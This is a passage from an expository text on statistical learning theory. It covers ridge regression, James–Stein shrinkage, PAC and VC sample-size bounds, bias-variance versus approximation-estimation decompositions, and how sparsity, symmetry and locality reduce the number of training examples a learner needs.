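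The benefit of a soft preference is limited in the same way. A guess of fixed strength saves a fixed number of readings, which is a small fraction of the number needed when the tolerance is strict. By contrast, knowing the right ten features in the earlier 100-feature regression cut the number of examples to about a tenth at every tolerance.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression does the same with regression coefficients. It adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, to the sum of squared errors that least squares minimises. The penalty moves the estimates towards zero, reflecting an assumption that the coefficients are small, and a larger λ makes that assumption stronger.

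According to an exercise in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), ridge regression gives the same answer as ordinary least squares on a data set with one artificial example added for each coefficient. In each added example, that coefficient's feature is √λ, and the other features and the output are zero. Adding these examples is like adding scale readings that all equal the catalogue weight, except that the added data are what we would see if no feature had any effect.

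In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) derived the error of ridge regression for independent Gaussian features of variance 1, the same setting as the 100-feature regression. They split the problem into separate directions, each a particular combination of the features. If the noise variance is 1, the error in each direction is the formula from the scale example, with the penalty λ in place of k, the average squared coefficient in place of D² (because the guess for every coefficient is zero), and a measure of how much the training data vary in that direction in place of n. In the directions where the data vary least, least squares has its largest variance, and ridge regression moves the estimate furthest towards zero.

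The best penalty λ is therefore again 1/D². More generally, it is the number of features times the noise variance, divided by the sum of the squared true coefficients, regardless of training-set size. If 100 features have a total signal variance of 1 and the noise variance is 1, the average squared coefficient is 0.01 and the best λ is 100. Under the usual approximation for large problems, ridge regression with this penalty needs about 990 examples to reach a tolerance of 0.1, compared with 1,101 for least squares.

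Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that with the best ridge penalty, an additional example never raises the expected error, whatever the true coefficients are. With least squares, an additional example can raise the expected error when the number of examples is close to the number of features. The proof assumes Gaussian features with equal variances. They construct a case with other features and uneven noise in which even the best-tuned ridge regression gets worse with more data.

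Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that some positive penalty always gives a smaller error than no penalty, as *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) recounts. In the scale example, the theorem holds because any k up to 2/D² helps. However, which penalties help depends on the unknown truth.

*A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (2026) addresses this difficulty for a version of ridge regression that moves the coefficients towards any chosen values, not only zero. With a fixed number of features, the user can reliably estimate the size of the noise from the data, but in the paper's approximation cannot estimate how far the chosen values are from the truth. The user has to supply that information, either as an average over plausible truths or as an upper limit on the distance.

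For the scale, the upper-limit rule becomes k = 1/D², with D set to the largest error we consider possible in the guess. The guess is then worth at least k readings as long as its true error is within that limit. Setting the limit too high adds fewer readings than setting it too low. If we allow for an error of 0.5 when the true error is 0.1, we need 193 readings to reach a tolerance of 0.005, instead of the 100 we would need at the best strength. If we allow for only 0.1 when the true error is 0.5, we need 700 instead of 196.

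### Stein's result

With a single unknown weight, using a guess at a fixed strength increases the expected error if the guess is bad enough. With three or more unknown quantities, we can avoid this. *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* (Stein, 1956) covers several unrelated quantities, each measured once with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The usual estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein proved that another rule has a smaller expected total squared error whatever the true values are. *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (James and Stein, 1961) gives an explicit formula for such a rule, the James–Stein estimator mentioned earlier.

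The scale example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose there are p quantities and our guess for each is zero. With n = 1, the best strength multiplies each reading by 1/(1 + k). Since k = 1/D², this equals 1 − 1/(D² + 1), where D² is now the average squared distance between the true values and the guesses. We don't know D², but the readings contain information about it. The noise adds 1 to each squared distance on average, so the average squared reading is an estimate of D² + 1. If S is the sum of the squared readings, this suggests multiplying every reading by 1 − p/S. The James–Stein rule is almost the same:

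estimate = (1 − (p − 2)/S) × reading

The rule uses the data to estimate how good the guesses are and sets the strength from that estimate. If the readings are far from the guesses, S is large and the rule hardly changes the readings. With only one or two quantities, the data provide too little information about the match, and James and Stein show that no rule beats the plain readings whatever the true values are.

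*Rethinking Mean Square Error* (2024) gives the total error of the James–Stein rule for 14 quantities that all lie at the same distance from the guess. The table compares it with the total error of the plain readings, of a fixed k of 4, and of the strength we would choose if we knew D.

| Distance D | Plain readings | Fixed k = 4 | James–Stein | Best strength, D known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.56 | 2.00 | 0 |
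| 0.5 | 14 | 2.80 | 4.45 | 2.80 |
| 1.25 | 14 | 14.56 | 9.58 | 8.54 |
| 2 | 14 | 36.40 | 11.83 | 11.20 |
| 2.5 | 14 | 56.56 | 12.53 | 12.07 |

The fixed strength does better than James–Stein when the guess is good but far worse when the guess is bad. James–Stein's error stays below 14 at any distance. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (2012) attributes the difference to the James–Stein rule adapting its strength to the readings, whereas a learner with a fixed prior belief moves its estimates by the same proportion however far they are from the guess.

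Stein's result weakens premise 4 of the standard argument, because a poorly matched assumption need not raise the total error if the learner can measure the match and adjust the strength. The number of examples saved still depends on the match. As the readings per quantity accumulate, the noise in each average shrinks, so the same guess lies further away relative to that noise and the rule's advantage shrinks. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) adapts the idea to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, using a different formula from the classical one.

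The guarantee covers only the total squared error. *Rethinking Mean Square Error* points out that the plain readings are better by other criteria and argues that the paradox comes from the choice of criterion. Moving all the estimates towards one guess can badly distort a few of them. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, describes a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in prostate cancer patients and healthy people. Most of the genes probably do not differ between the groups, so the James–Stein rule multiplies every reading by 0.224. A gene with a reading of 4 could well be one the researchers were looking for, but its estimate is only about 0.9. A more flexible method, which learns from all 6,033 readings how an estimate should depend on the size of the reading, gives 2.56 for the same gene.

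## Approximation error, estimation error and sample-size bounds

Bias and variance describe a learner's predictions averaged over many training sets. Most theorems about sample complexity instead compare the learner's output with the best function in its hypothesis class. Suppose a learner can output only straight lines and the true function is a curve. Even the best line has some excess error, called the approximation error. Because the learner has only a finite training set, it usually picks a slightly worse line, and the additional error is the estimation error.

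excess error = approximation error + estimation error

The regression that kept ten of 100 features had an approximation error of 0.05, which was the signal in the 90 features it omitted, and an expected estimation error of 10.5/(N − 11).

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describe a tradeoff in which a larger class lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error. The theory has traditionally concentrated on the estimation error. They add that statisticians call the estimation error "variance" and the approximation error "bias". The two pairs of terms have different meanings, and the difference affects the standard argument.

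### A bound for a finite class

Suppose the output is yes or no, there is no noise, and the hypothesis class H contains a finite number |H| of functions, one of which is the true function. The approximation error is then zero. The learner picks any function that agrees with every training example. We want its error rate on new cases to be at most ε, and we accept a small probability δ that it isn't. A training set of size n is large enough if

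n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, contains the proof. Here, a function is bad if its error rate is above ε.

1. A bad function agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so it agrees with all n of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
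3. There are at most |H| bad functions. The probability that at least one of them agrees with all n examples is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most |H|e^(−εn).
4. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for n gives the bound.

If every bad function gets at least one training example wrong, any function that fits them all is good. The proof works for any distribution of inputs, as long as the training examples and the new cases come from the same one. It also works whichever function in H is true and however the learner chooses among the functions that fit.

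One possible class of rules for 20 yes-or-no inputs is the conjunctions, such as "input 3 is on and input 7 is off". A conjunction can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. This gives 3²⁰ rules, plus one that always answers no, or about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of this number is 21.97, and ln(1/δ) is 3.00 for δ = 0.05, so the bound for ε = 0.1 is 250 examples. Finding a conjunction that fits the examples is easy. Mohri, in *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets*, describes a learner that starts with every possible requirement and crosses out those that a "yes" example violates.

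Now suppose that the class contains all yes-or-no functions of the 20 inputs. The inputs have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a function can output yes or no for each, so |H| is 2 to the power 1,048,576. The bound is about 7.3 million examples, seven times the number of combinations, partly because random examples repeat. This many examples is sufficient, but fewer can be enough. If all combinations are equally likely, a learner that memorizes every example and gets every unseen combination wrong reaches an error rate of 0.1 after about 2.4 million examples, about a third of the bound.

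Sample complexity was defined earlier in terms of expected error, so we convert the bound to that form. Steps 2 and 3 hold for every error level, and integrating the bound they give over all levels yields an expected error of at most (ln|H| + 1)/n. For conjunctions, 230 examples are enough to bring the expected error down to 0.1.

Variance doesn't appear in this proof. A hard constraint reduces the number of examples needed because it leaves fewer bad functions that could fit the data by luck, whether or not premise 2 holds. Halving the class saves (ln 2)/ε examples, about seven at this tolerance, whichever half we remove, as long as the true function remains. A refinement that gives each function its own weight extends the bound to soft preferences.

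### When no function in the class is right

If the constraint removes the true function, every function in the class makes some mistakes, and the learner can only choose the one that makes the fewest on the training set. Mohri gives a bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of every function in the class is within

√((ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2n))

of its true error. If this gap is at most 0.05, the function with the lowest training error is within 0.1 of the best in the class, because the learner can misjudge each of the two by at most 0.05. For the 20-input conjunctions, this takes 5,133 examples instead of 250, and the approximation error remains on top.

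The first bound is lower because, when the true function makes no mistakes, one mistake is enough to eliminate any other function. When every function makes mistakes, the learner has to distinguish between error rates such as 30% and 35%, which takes many more examples. Halving the tolerance then quadruples the bound instead of doubling it. A slightly wrong constraint can therefore lose much of its guaranteed reduction in sample size, in addition to introducing approximation error.

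### VC dimension

Counting functions doesn't help when the class is infinite, such as all intervals on a line. The usual substitute is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Given two points, an interval can contain both, only the left one, only the right one, or neither, so intervals can label two points in all four ways. Given three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2. The VC dimension of a finite class H is at most log₂|H|.

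Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, prove that a single sample size can work for every true function in a class and every distribution of inputs if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. If the dimension is d, any learner that fits the examples needs at most the larger of (4/ε)log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)log₂(13/ε) examples. Haussler used the VC dimension to measure class size in 1986, with a lower dimension meaning a stronger inductive bias.

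Such general bounds can be far too high. In one example from Blumer and colleagues, a learner must identify men of "medium build", defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet. The learner draws the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have a VC dimension of 4, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the general bound is 2,248 examples. But the learner can be wrong only in the four strips between its rectangle and the true one, and a direct argument about those strips gives a bound of (4/ε)ln(4/δ), or 176 examples.

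Haussler, in *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework*, calls the general bounds "overly pessimistic in practice". They cover the worst true function and the worst distribution, so a plot of the error bound against training-set size lies above the learning curve for any particular task. Comparing the bounds for two learners therefore can't establish which one needs fewer examples on a given task. For neural networks, Haussler gives an upper limit on the VC dimension that is slightly more than the number of adjustable weights. The resulting sample-size bound for an overparameterised network exceeds the number of training examples, so it guarantees nothing.

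### How the two splits are related

Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, list about twenty papers, textbooks and lecture notes that equate the two splits or blur them, and derive the exact relation. For squared error, consider f̄, the learner's average prediction over training sets, as a predictor in its own right. Its excess error is the squared statistical bias, and the variance is the further error of a trained function, on average. The approximation–estimation split uses the best function in the class in place of f̄. Comparing the two gives

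squared statistical bias = approximation error + estimation bias

variance = estimation variance + optimisation error

The estimation bias is the error of f̄ minus the error of the best function in the class. The estimation variance is the expected error of the function that fits the training set best, minus the error of f̄. These two terms add up to the expected estimation error. The optimisation error is the expected error of the function that the learner outputs, minus the expected error of the one that fits the training set best.

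In the scale example, the learner has four readings and a catalogue guess that is wrong by 0.5 and counts as four readings. The learner could output any weight, so the approximation error is zero and the squared statistical bias of 0.0625 is all estimation bias. The best fit to the readings is their plain average, which has an expected error of 0.25, so the estimation variance is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. The learner's expected error is 0.125, so the optimisation error is 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125. The learner's variance is the sum of the estimation variance and the optimisation error, 0.1875 − 0.125 = 0.0625.

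"Optimisation error" usually refers to an algorithm's failure to find the best fit to the training data, but here the learner deliberately avoids that fit and predicts better as a result. The approximation error depends only on which functions the class contains, so a soft preference among those functions does not change it.

### When the average lies outside the class

The estimation bias can be negative. Brown and Ali's example uses regression stumps, which split the inputs at one threshold and predict one value on each side. One stump has its threshold at 1.6 and the values 6.1 and 9, and the other has its threshold at 2.1 and the values 7 and 9.8. If both predict the lower value on the left, their average is 6.55 up to 1.6, then 8 up to 2.1, then 9.4. No stump can represent this three-level function, and it may fit the truth better than any stump.

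Suppose the true function is exactly this average, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 3, and the learner outputs each stump for half of its training sets. The statistical bias is zero, so the learner's excess error is all variance, about 0.32. The best possible stump, with its threshold at 1.6, has an excess error of 0.21. This is the approximation error, so the estimation bias is −0.21.

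Every function this learner can output has an excess error of at least 0.21, so its sample complexity is infinite for any tolerance below 0.21. This is true even though its statistical bias is zero at this training-set size. If the learner always picks the stump that fits the data best, it will converge to the best stump as the training set grows. Its variance will go to zero and its squared bias will rise from 0 to 0.21. According to premise 3, variance is the part of the error that more data removes, but here more data turns much of it into bias.

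Brown and Ali also ran an experiment with regression trees, which make a sequence of such splits. The true function was x + 5 sin(2x) for inputs between 0 and 15, with noise of standard deviation 3. They trained trees of increasing depth on 1,000 training sets of 100 examples each. Beyond a depth of 6, the bias was zero because the negative estimation bias cancelled the approximation error. The approximation error was still above zero, since a tree of limited depth predicts only finitely many constant values and cannot reproduce a smooth curve. They obtained similar results for nearest neighbours.

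The size of the effect in this experiment is less certain, because Brown and Ali used the best of their 1,000 trained trees in place of the best possible tree of each depth. A tree of depth 7 can have 128 regions, and with equal regions its squared error here would be only about 0.06, compared with a noise variance of 9. A tree trained on 100 noisy points is unlikely to get close to that. Their estimates of the approximation error and of the size of the negative estimation bias are therefore probably too large by the same amount, which leaves the total bias unchanged.

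The staircase-shaped trees in Dietterich and Kong's experiments were a similar case. A small statistical bias is therefore weak evidence that a learner's assumptions match the task. Because the expected estimation error can't be negative, a negative estimation bias also requires an estimation variance at least as large in magnitude. A learner that outputs a single tree incurs all of this variance, while one that averages many trees can avoid much of it.

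### When the two splits coincide

An average of linear functions is linear, so the estimation bias of a linear learner can't be negative. For ordinary least squares, Brown and Ali conclude that the estimation bias is zero, because the fitted coefficients are correct on average. The optimisation error is also zero, because least squares finds the best fit. The squared bias then equals the approximation error, and the variance equals the expected estimation error, as in the regression on ten of 100 features.

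This conclusion needs an unstated condition, that the part of the true function the linear model misses averages to zero at every combination of the features it uses. Otherwise, the fitted coefficients can be wrong on average when the training inputs are random. Suppose x is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the output is exactly x², and the learner fits a line through the origin to two examples. The best slope is 1.8. The fitted slope is 1 if both inputs are 1, 2 if both are 2, and 1.8 otherwise, so its average is 1.65. The squared bias is 0.456, while the approximation error is 0.4. The gap shrinks as the training set grows, so for least squares with plenty of data the two splits nearly agree.

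### Other measures of error

The approximation–estimation split works for any loss, or measure of error, but the bias-variance decomposition extends only to some, mainly the Bregman divergences. Each Bregman divergence is defined by a strictly convex curve. The loss is the gap, at the true value, between the curve and its tangent drawn at the predicted value. The curve y² gives the squared error, and another curve gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence differs from cross-entropy, the usual training loss for neural network classifiers, only by an amount that doesn't depend on the prediction.

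The decomposition for these losses has the same three terms, but it may need a different kind of average. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence with two classes, we average the logarithms of the odds. Suppose the learner predicts a probability of 0.5 on half of all training sets and 0.9 on the other half. The odds are 1 and 9, and averaging their logarithms gives odds of 3, so the central prediction is 0.75. If the true probability is also 0.75, the bias is zero and the excess loss is all variance, 0.112. Brown and Ali prove their relation between the two splits for all Bregman divergences.

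A loss has a "clean" bias-variance decomposition if the noise depends only on the true outputs, the variance only on the predictions, and the bias only on the central value of each. In *Bias-variance decompositions*, Heskes (2025) proves that, among continuous losses that are zero only when the prediction is exactly right, only Bregman divergences have one, up to a relabelling of the scale. Squared error is the only symmetric loss that has one, again up to relabelling. This excludes absolute error and other losses that give less weight to outliers.

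Heskes also excludes zero-one loss, which counts a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. That loss is not continuous, but we can check this exclusion with an example. Suppose 60% of training sets lead the learner to answer yes. Its error rate is 0.4 if the truth is yes and 0.6 if the truth is no. Whichever answer we treat as central, the bias is 0 if that answer is true and 1 if it is false. If the variance were the same in both cases, the two error rates would differ by 1, but they differ by 0.2.

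Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, keeps the definitions and gives up the simple sum. The central prediction is the learner's most frequent answer. The bias B at an input is 0 if this answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the variance V is the probability of giving any other answer. With two classes and no noise,

error rate = B + (1 − 2B)V

Variance lowers the error where the learner is usually wrong, as in Dietterich and Kong's decomposition, but they define the variance there as negative instead of subtracting a positive variance. If a stronger assumption makes a learner give the same wrong answer 90% of the time instead of 60%, its variance at that input falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and its error rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9. With more than two classes, variance helps less, because a different answer may also be wrong.

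Domingos measured bias and variance on 30 standard data sets, using 100 resampled training sets for each. Decision trees had the lowest error at an intermediate maximum depth on only ten data sets, with a single split on six, and with unlimited depth on 14. For nearest neighbours, raising the number of neighbours from 1 to 21 increased the average bias by 4.9 percentage points and lowered the net effect of variance by only 0.8. In these tests, the lower variance of the more restrictive setting often did not make up for its higher bias. Because noise is difficult to estimate, Domingos assumed that the data had none, so some of the measured bias may be noise.

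## How many examples symmetry, locality and sparsity save

Sharper results than the general sample-size bounds exist for sparsity, symmetry and locality. They put an upper bound on the error of a learner that uses one of these assumptions, and the best also include a proof that a learner without it must do worse.

### Sparsity

In the 100-feature regression, the learner that kept ten features was told which ten to keep. More often we believe only that a few features matter, without knowing which. Suppose that s of the d features affect the output and the noise variance is 1. After n examples, least squares on all the features has an excess error of roughly d/n, while a learner that assumes sparsity can reach one of order s·ln(d)/n. *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression* (2009) proves the sparse rate under regularity conditions on the features, and also that no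 method can improve on it in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose the features are exactly uncorrelated in the training set. Each least-squares coefficient is then the true coefficient plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/n. If d true coefficients are zero, the largest of their estimates is about √(2 ln d/n). This grows very slowly, from 3.0/√n for 100 features to 4.3/√n for 10,000. The learner can therefore set every estimate below this threshold to zero and move the others towards zero by the same amount. The irrelevant features then add almost no error, and each relevant one adds at most (2 ln d + 1)/n:

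excess error ≤ s(2 ln d + 1)/n, approximately

The table gives the number of examples that guarantee a tolerance of 0.1 when ten features matter.

| Features | Least squares on all | The right ten known | Ten matter, unknown which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,020 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1,940 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100 | 2,860 |

With 100 features, finding the right ten takes as many examples as using only those ten saves. Beyond that, each hundredfold increase in the number of features requires only about 920 more examples. The last column is slightly optimistic, because features cannot all be uncorrelated when they outnumber the examples.

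The finite-class bound grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten features out of 10,000, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 77.

The saving comes from lower variance. With 10,000 features, least squares has a variance of 10,000/n and no statistical bias. The threshold rule has a variance of about 10/n, but it moves every large estimate towards zero, so its squared bias can reach 184/n. Most of the remaining error is therefore statistical bias, even though the sparsity assumption is exactly right. This agrees with Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber's result that every method with the best worst-case error on sparse problems has a squared bias of that order.

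For regression with correlated features, trying every subset is usually too slow. A common alternative is to penalize the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The 2009 paper notes that such methods reach the same rate but need slightly stronger conditions on the features. It also covers approximate sparsity, where the coefficients' absolute values sum to at most R but none has to be zero. The best worst-case error is then of order R√(ln d/n), so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples, compared with ten times under exact sparsity. In *Minimax rates of ℓp-losses for high-dimensional linear regression models* (2019), the rate for exact sparsity stays at s·ln(d)/n when the features contain measurement errors.

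A ridge penalty, on the sum of squared coefficients, doesn't change if we rotate the coefficient vector, so it cannot favour vectors with only a few nonzero entries. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, recount a 2004 result by Andrew Ng on classification. Ng showed that a range of learners with this rotational symmetry need a number of examples proportional to d on some tasks, far more than a learner with the absolute-value penalty needs.

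### Symmetry

A function is invariant under a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. For example, the answer to "is there a cat in this picture?" should not change when the cat moves to the left. A set of transformations forms a group if it contains the inverse of each member and the result of performing any two in a row. Shifting a row of d pixels in a circle, so that pixels pushed off one end reappear at the other, gives a group of d shifts.

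If the true function in the 100-feature regression is invariant under circular shifts of the features, it must give all 100 features the same weight. A learner that assumes this has one coefficient to estimate instead of 100. By the earlier formula, its excess error is 1/(N − 2), so it needs 12 examples to reach a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 1,101. If the function is instead a sum of products of two features, there are 5,050 possible products, each with its own coefficient. Under shift invariance, all products with the same distance between their two features share a coefficient, which leaves 51. In both cases the symmetry divides the number of unknowns by about 100, the size of the group, and the saving comes from lower variance.

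Most theorems about symmetry use kernel regression, which can fit curved functions without a list of products. A kernel K(x, x′) is a measure of similarity between two inputs. The learner predicts a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the n training inputs:

f(x) = a₁K(x₁, x) + … + aₙK(xₙ, x)

Kernel regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared training error plus a penalty on the size of the learned function f, as in ridge regression. To build in a symmetry, we replace the kernel K(x, x′) with its average over all transformed copies of x. If the symmetry is shifting, an image and its shifted copy then count as identical. Kernel regression is of interest partly because very wide neural networks behave like it under some training conditions.

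Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, compare the two kernels for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, when the true function is invariant under a group G of permutations of the coordinates. As n grows with d fixed, their error bound for the invariant kernel approaches the bound for the ordinary kernel with |G| times as many examples, where |G| is the number of permutations in the group. They show that a factor of |G| is the largest possible gain under their assumptions. With d = 12, |G| is 12 for circular shifts and about 479 million for all permutations.

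At any given penalty, both kernels have the same approximation error, because the ordinary kernel can represent an invariant function just as well. The invariant kernel has up to |G| times fewer effective parameters, which lowers the variance. With less variance, the best penalty is weaker, which reduces the statistical bias too.

The full saving, a factor equal to the size of the group, can require a very large training set. Consider polynomials in ten variables that are invariant under all 10! = 3,628,800 permutations. At degree 2 there are 55 products of variables and two invariant combinations, a ratio of 27.5. At degree 10 the ratio is about 2,200. It approaches 3.6 million only at much higher degrees, and a learner needs a great deal of data to fit those. Bietti and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations with 12-dimensional inputs and up to 5,000 examples. The group that shifts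 coordinates within blocks of two has 64 members and the group for blocks of six has 36, but the improvement for blocks of two appeared only with more examples.

Symmetry also doesn't change how slowly error shrinks in high dimensions. If the true function has a bounded slope and no other structure, the error bound shrinks as n^(−2/(d+1)). With d = 12, reducing the bound to a tenth takes about 3.2 million times as many examples, whether or not the learner uses the symmetry. The analysis also extends to functions that are only nearly invariant, for example under small local rearrangements of pixels. For these functions the gain can be exponential in d, but a stronger smoothing assumption can then raise the approximation error.

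A continuous group, such as the rotations of an object in space, has infinitely many members, so a factor of |G| would make no sense. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, cover this case by treating all transformed copies of an input as one point. If D is the dimension of the resulting space, V its volume and t the number of derivatives the true function has, the excess error is proportional to

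(V/n)^(t/(t + D/2))

up to a factor that depends on D and the noise. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. A finite group divides the volume by |G|, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by |G|. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and circular shifts in both directions, the factor is 784. A continuous group lowers the dimension D and so changes the exponent.

Four points in three-dimensional space have 12 coordinates. If the output stays the same when we move or rotate all the points together, D falls from 12 to 6. With t = 8, reducing the error to a tenth then takes about 24 times as many examples, instead of 56 times. If the order of the points doesn't matter either, the number of examples needed falls by a further factor of 4! = 24.

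We can see where the factor of |G| comes from by looking at functions on a circle. We can write any such function as a sum of waves, sin(kθ) and cos(kθ), and learning the function means estimating a coefficient for each wave. If the function is also symmetric under left-right reflection, only the sines with odd k and the cosines with even k can appear. Half of the coefficients drop out, which halves the variance. This matches |G| = 2, since the group contains two transformations, "reflect" and "do nothing". Tahmasebi and Jegelka extend this count to general curved spaces and groups.

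Averaging a kernel over all orderings of 20 points would take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* (2025) avoids such sums with an algorithm whose running time depends on the group size only through the cube of its logarithm. The output is exactly invariant and the error has the usual exponent, but the bound doesn't include the factor of |G|. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) covers outputs that transform with the input, as the predicted direction of a force does when the object rotates. Its error rate improves as if each example counted m times, where m measures how often the same symmetric component recurs in the data.

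*Group Invariant Spectral Embedding* (2026) finds that in a different task, describing data by a few coordinates, a symmetry group of dimension p lowers the dimension in the exponent of the number of examples needed by p. With p = 3, as for rotations in space, the symmetry saves a further factor of about 32 in examples each time we make the tolerance ten times stricter.

None of these savings is guaranteed. For two-layer networks with a built-in symmetry, *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) proves only that the symmetry doesn't increase a standard measure of the class's complexity. Proving a reduction that depends on the size of the symmetry group requires further assumptions about the inputs. For instance, if every training image were a uniform grey, shifting it would change nothing, and shift invariance would save no examples.

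### When the saving comes from statistical bias

Bietti and colleagues keep the dimension d fixed while the number of examples n grows. Images have thousands of pixels, so it may be more realistic to let d and n grow together. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) do this in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere or the corners of a cube. The saving in their theorem depends on the number of invariant polynomials, not directly on the size of the group. It is a factor of about d for circular shifts of a row of d pixels, and also for continuous shifts of a signal made of d waves, although that group is infinite. For square images shifted only horizontally, it is √d.

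The true function is the sum of a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. With many more than d² but far fewer than d³ examples, the ordinary kernel learns the linear and quadratic parts almost perfectly and predicts close to zero for the higher-degree parts. Its excess error is the mean square of the part it has not learned. The invariant kernel learns the same parts equally well with d times fewer examples.

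Suppose d = 1,000, and we have 30,000 examples of a shift-invariant function whose linear part has variance 0.6 and whose quadratic part has variance 0.4. The ordinary kernel needs many more than 1,000 examples to learn the linear part and many more than 1,000,000 to learn the quadratic part, so it learns only the linear part, and its excess error is about 0.4. The invariant kernel needs many more than 1,000 examples to learn the quadratic part, so it learns both parts, and its excess error is close to zero.

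The ordinary kernel's error of 0.4 is statistical bias. For almost every training set of this size, it returns nearly the same function, the linear part of the true function. Its variance is therefore close to zero, and noise in the outputs adds almost nothing to it. The invariant kernel also has very little variance. It needs fewer examples because it has less statistical bias.

A calculation shows why the missing part counts as bias. With 1,000 features there are 500,500 products of two, and 30,000 examples cannot determine that many coefficients. A learner might pick the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients among those that fit the data exactly. If the products behaved like independent Gaussian features, this solution would recover on average 30,000/500,500, or 6%, of each true coefficient. The squared bias would then be 0.94² = 88% of the quadratic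 signal, and the variance from the choice of examples would be 0.06 × 0.94, or about 6% of it. Shift invariance reduces the 500,500 coefficients to 501, which 30,000 examples can easily determine.

Premise 2 attributes the saving to lower variance, and premise 4 treats statistical bias as the downside of a strong assumption. Here the stronger assumption lowers the statistical bias and barely changes the variance. Premise 3 also fits badly, because the error that more data would remove is bias. The standard argument's conclusion still holds, since the well-matched constraint cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about 1,000. The result is consistent with Bietti and colleagues' finding that the gain comes from reducing estimation error. Both kernels can represent the whole function, so their approximation error is zero, and in Brown and Ali's terms the 0.4 is estimation bias.

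After training with the ordinary kernel, we can average the learner's predictions over all shifts of the new input, which makes the result exactly invariant. Mei and colleagues prove that this gains almost nothing. Averaging removes any error that varies between shifted copies, but it can't restore a quadratic part that the learner never found. By contrast, adding every shifted copy of each training example before training gives exactly the same predictions as the invariant kernel, but it takes much more computation. In the example, the training set would grow from 30,000 to 30 million examples.

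Averaging outputs can also increase the error, and *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) gives an example where the increase is arbitrarily large. This can happen when the data contain some transformed versions of an input more often than others. The learner may be accurate only on the versions it has seen, and averaging mixes in its inaccurate predictions for the rest.

Mei and colleagues tested the theory on three shift-invariant functions (linear, quadratic and cubic), with d = 30 and no noise. The ordinary kernel's error dropped at sample sizes of order d, d² and d³ respectively, while the invariant kernel's error dropped at order 1, d and d². They also trained both kernels on images of handwritten digits, each shifted by a random amount. The invariant kernel needed far fewer examples to reach the same error, and its advantage grew with the amount of detail in the images before levelling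 off.

### Locality and weight sharing

In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer receives the whole input and has its own weights. A convolutional network restricts each unit to a small patch of the input (locality) and gives all units the same weights (weight sharing). A locally connected network has locality without weight sharing.

A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one by setting some weights to zero and others equal. Its larger hypothesis class is therefore not enough to prove that it needs more examples, because training might happen to find the convolutional solution. Li and colleagues got around this by using a property of the usual training algorithm. If a fully connected network starts from Gaussian random weights and trains by gradient descent, rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way doesn't change its predictions,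 on average over the starting weights. Every rotated version of a function is therefore exactly as hard for the network to learn as the original, and it needs enough examples to tell all of these versions apart.

In their main task, the input consists of 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label says whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second half. Specifying one rotated version of this rule takes on the order of d² numbers. They prove that any learner with the rotation property needs at least a constant times d² examples to get below a certain error rate, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on d.

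For a related regression task, they give an exact count. The output is a weighted sum of the squares of d Gaussian inputs, with unknown weights and no noise. To bring the squared error down to a fraction ε of the output's mean square, a learner with the rotation property needs at least

(1 − ε)·d(d + 3)/2 − 1

examples, while a convolutional network needs at most d. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the numbers are 4,634 and 100. The theorem doesn't divide the error into bias and variance. But it implies that n examples remove at most a fraction (n + 1)/5,150 of the error, much as in the minimum-norm calculation above, where a learner with few examples has mostly statistical bias.

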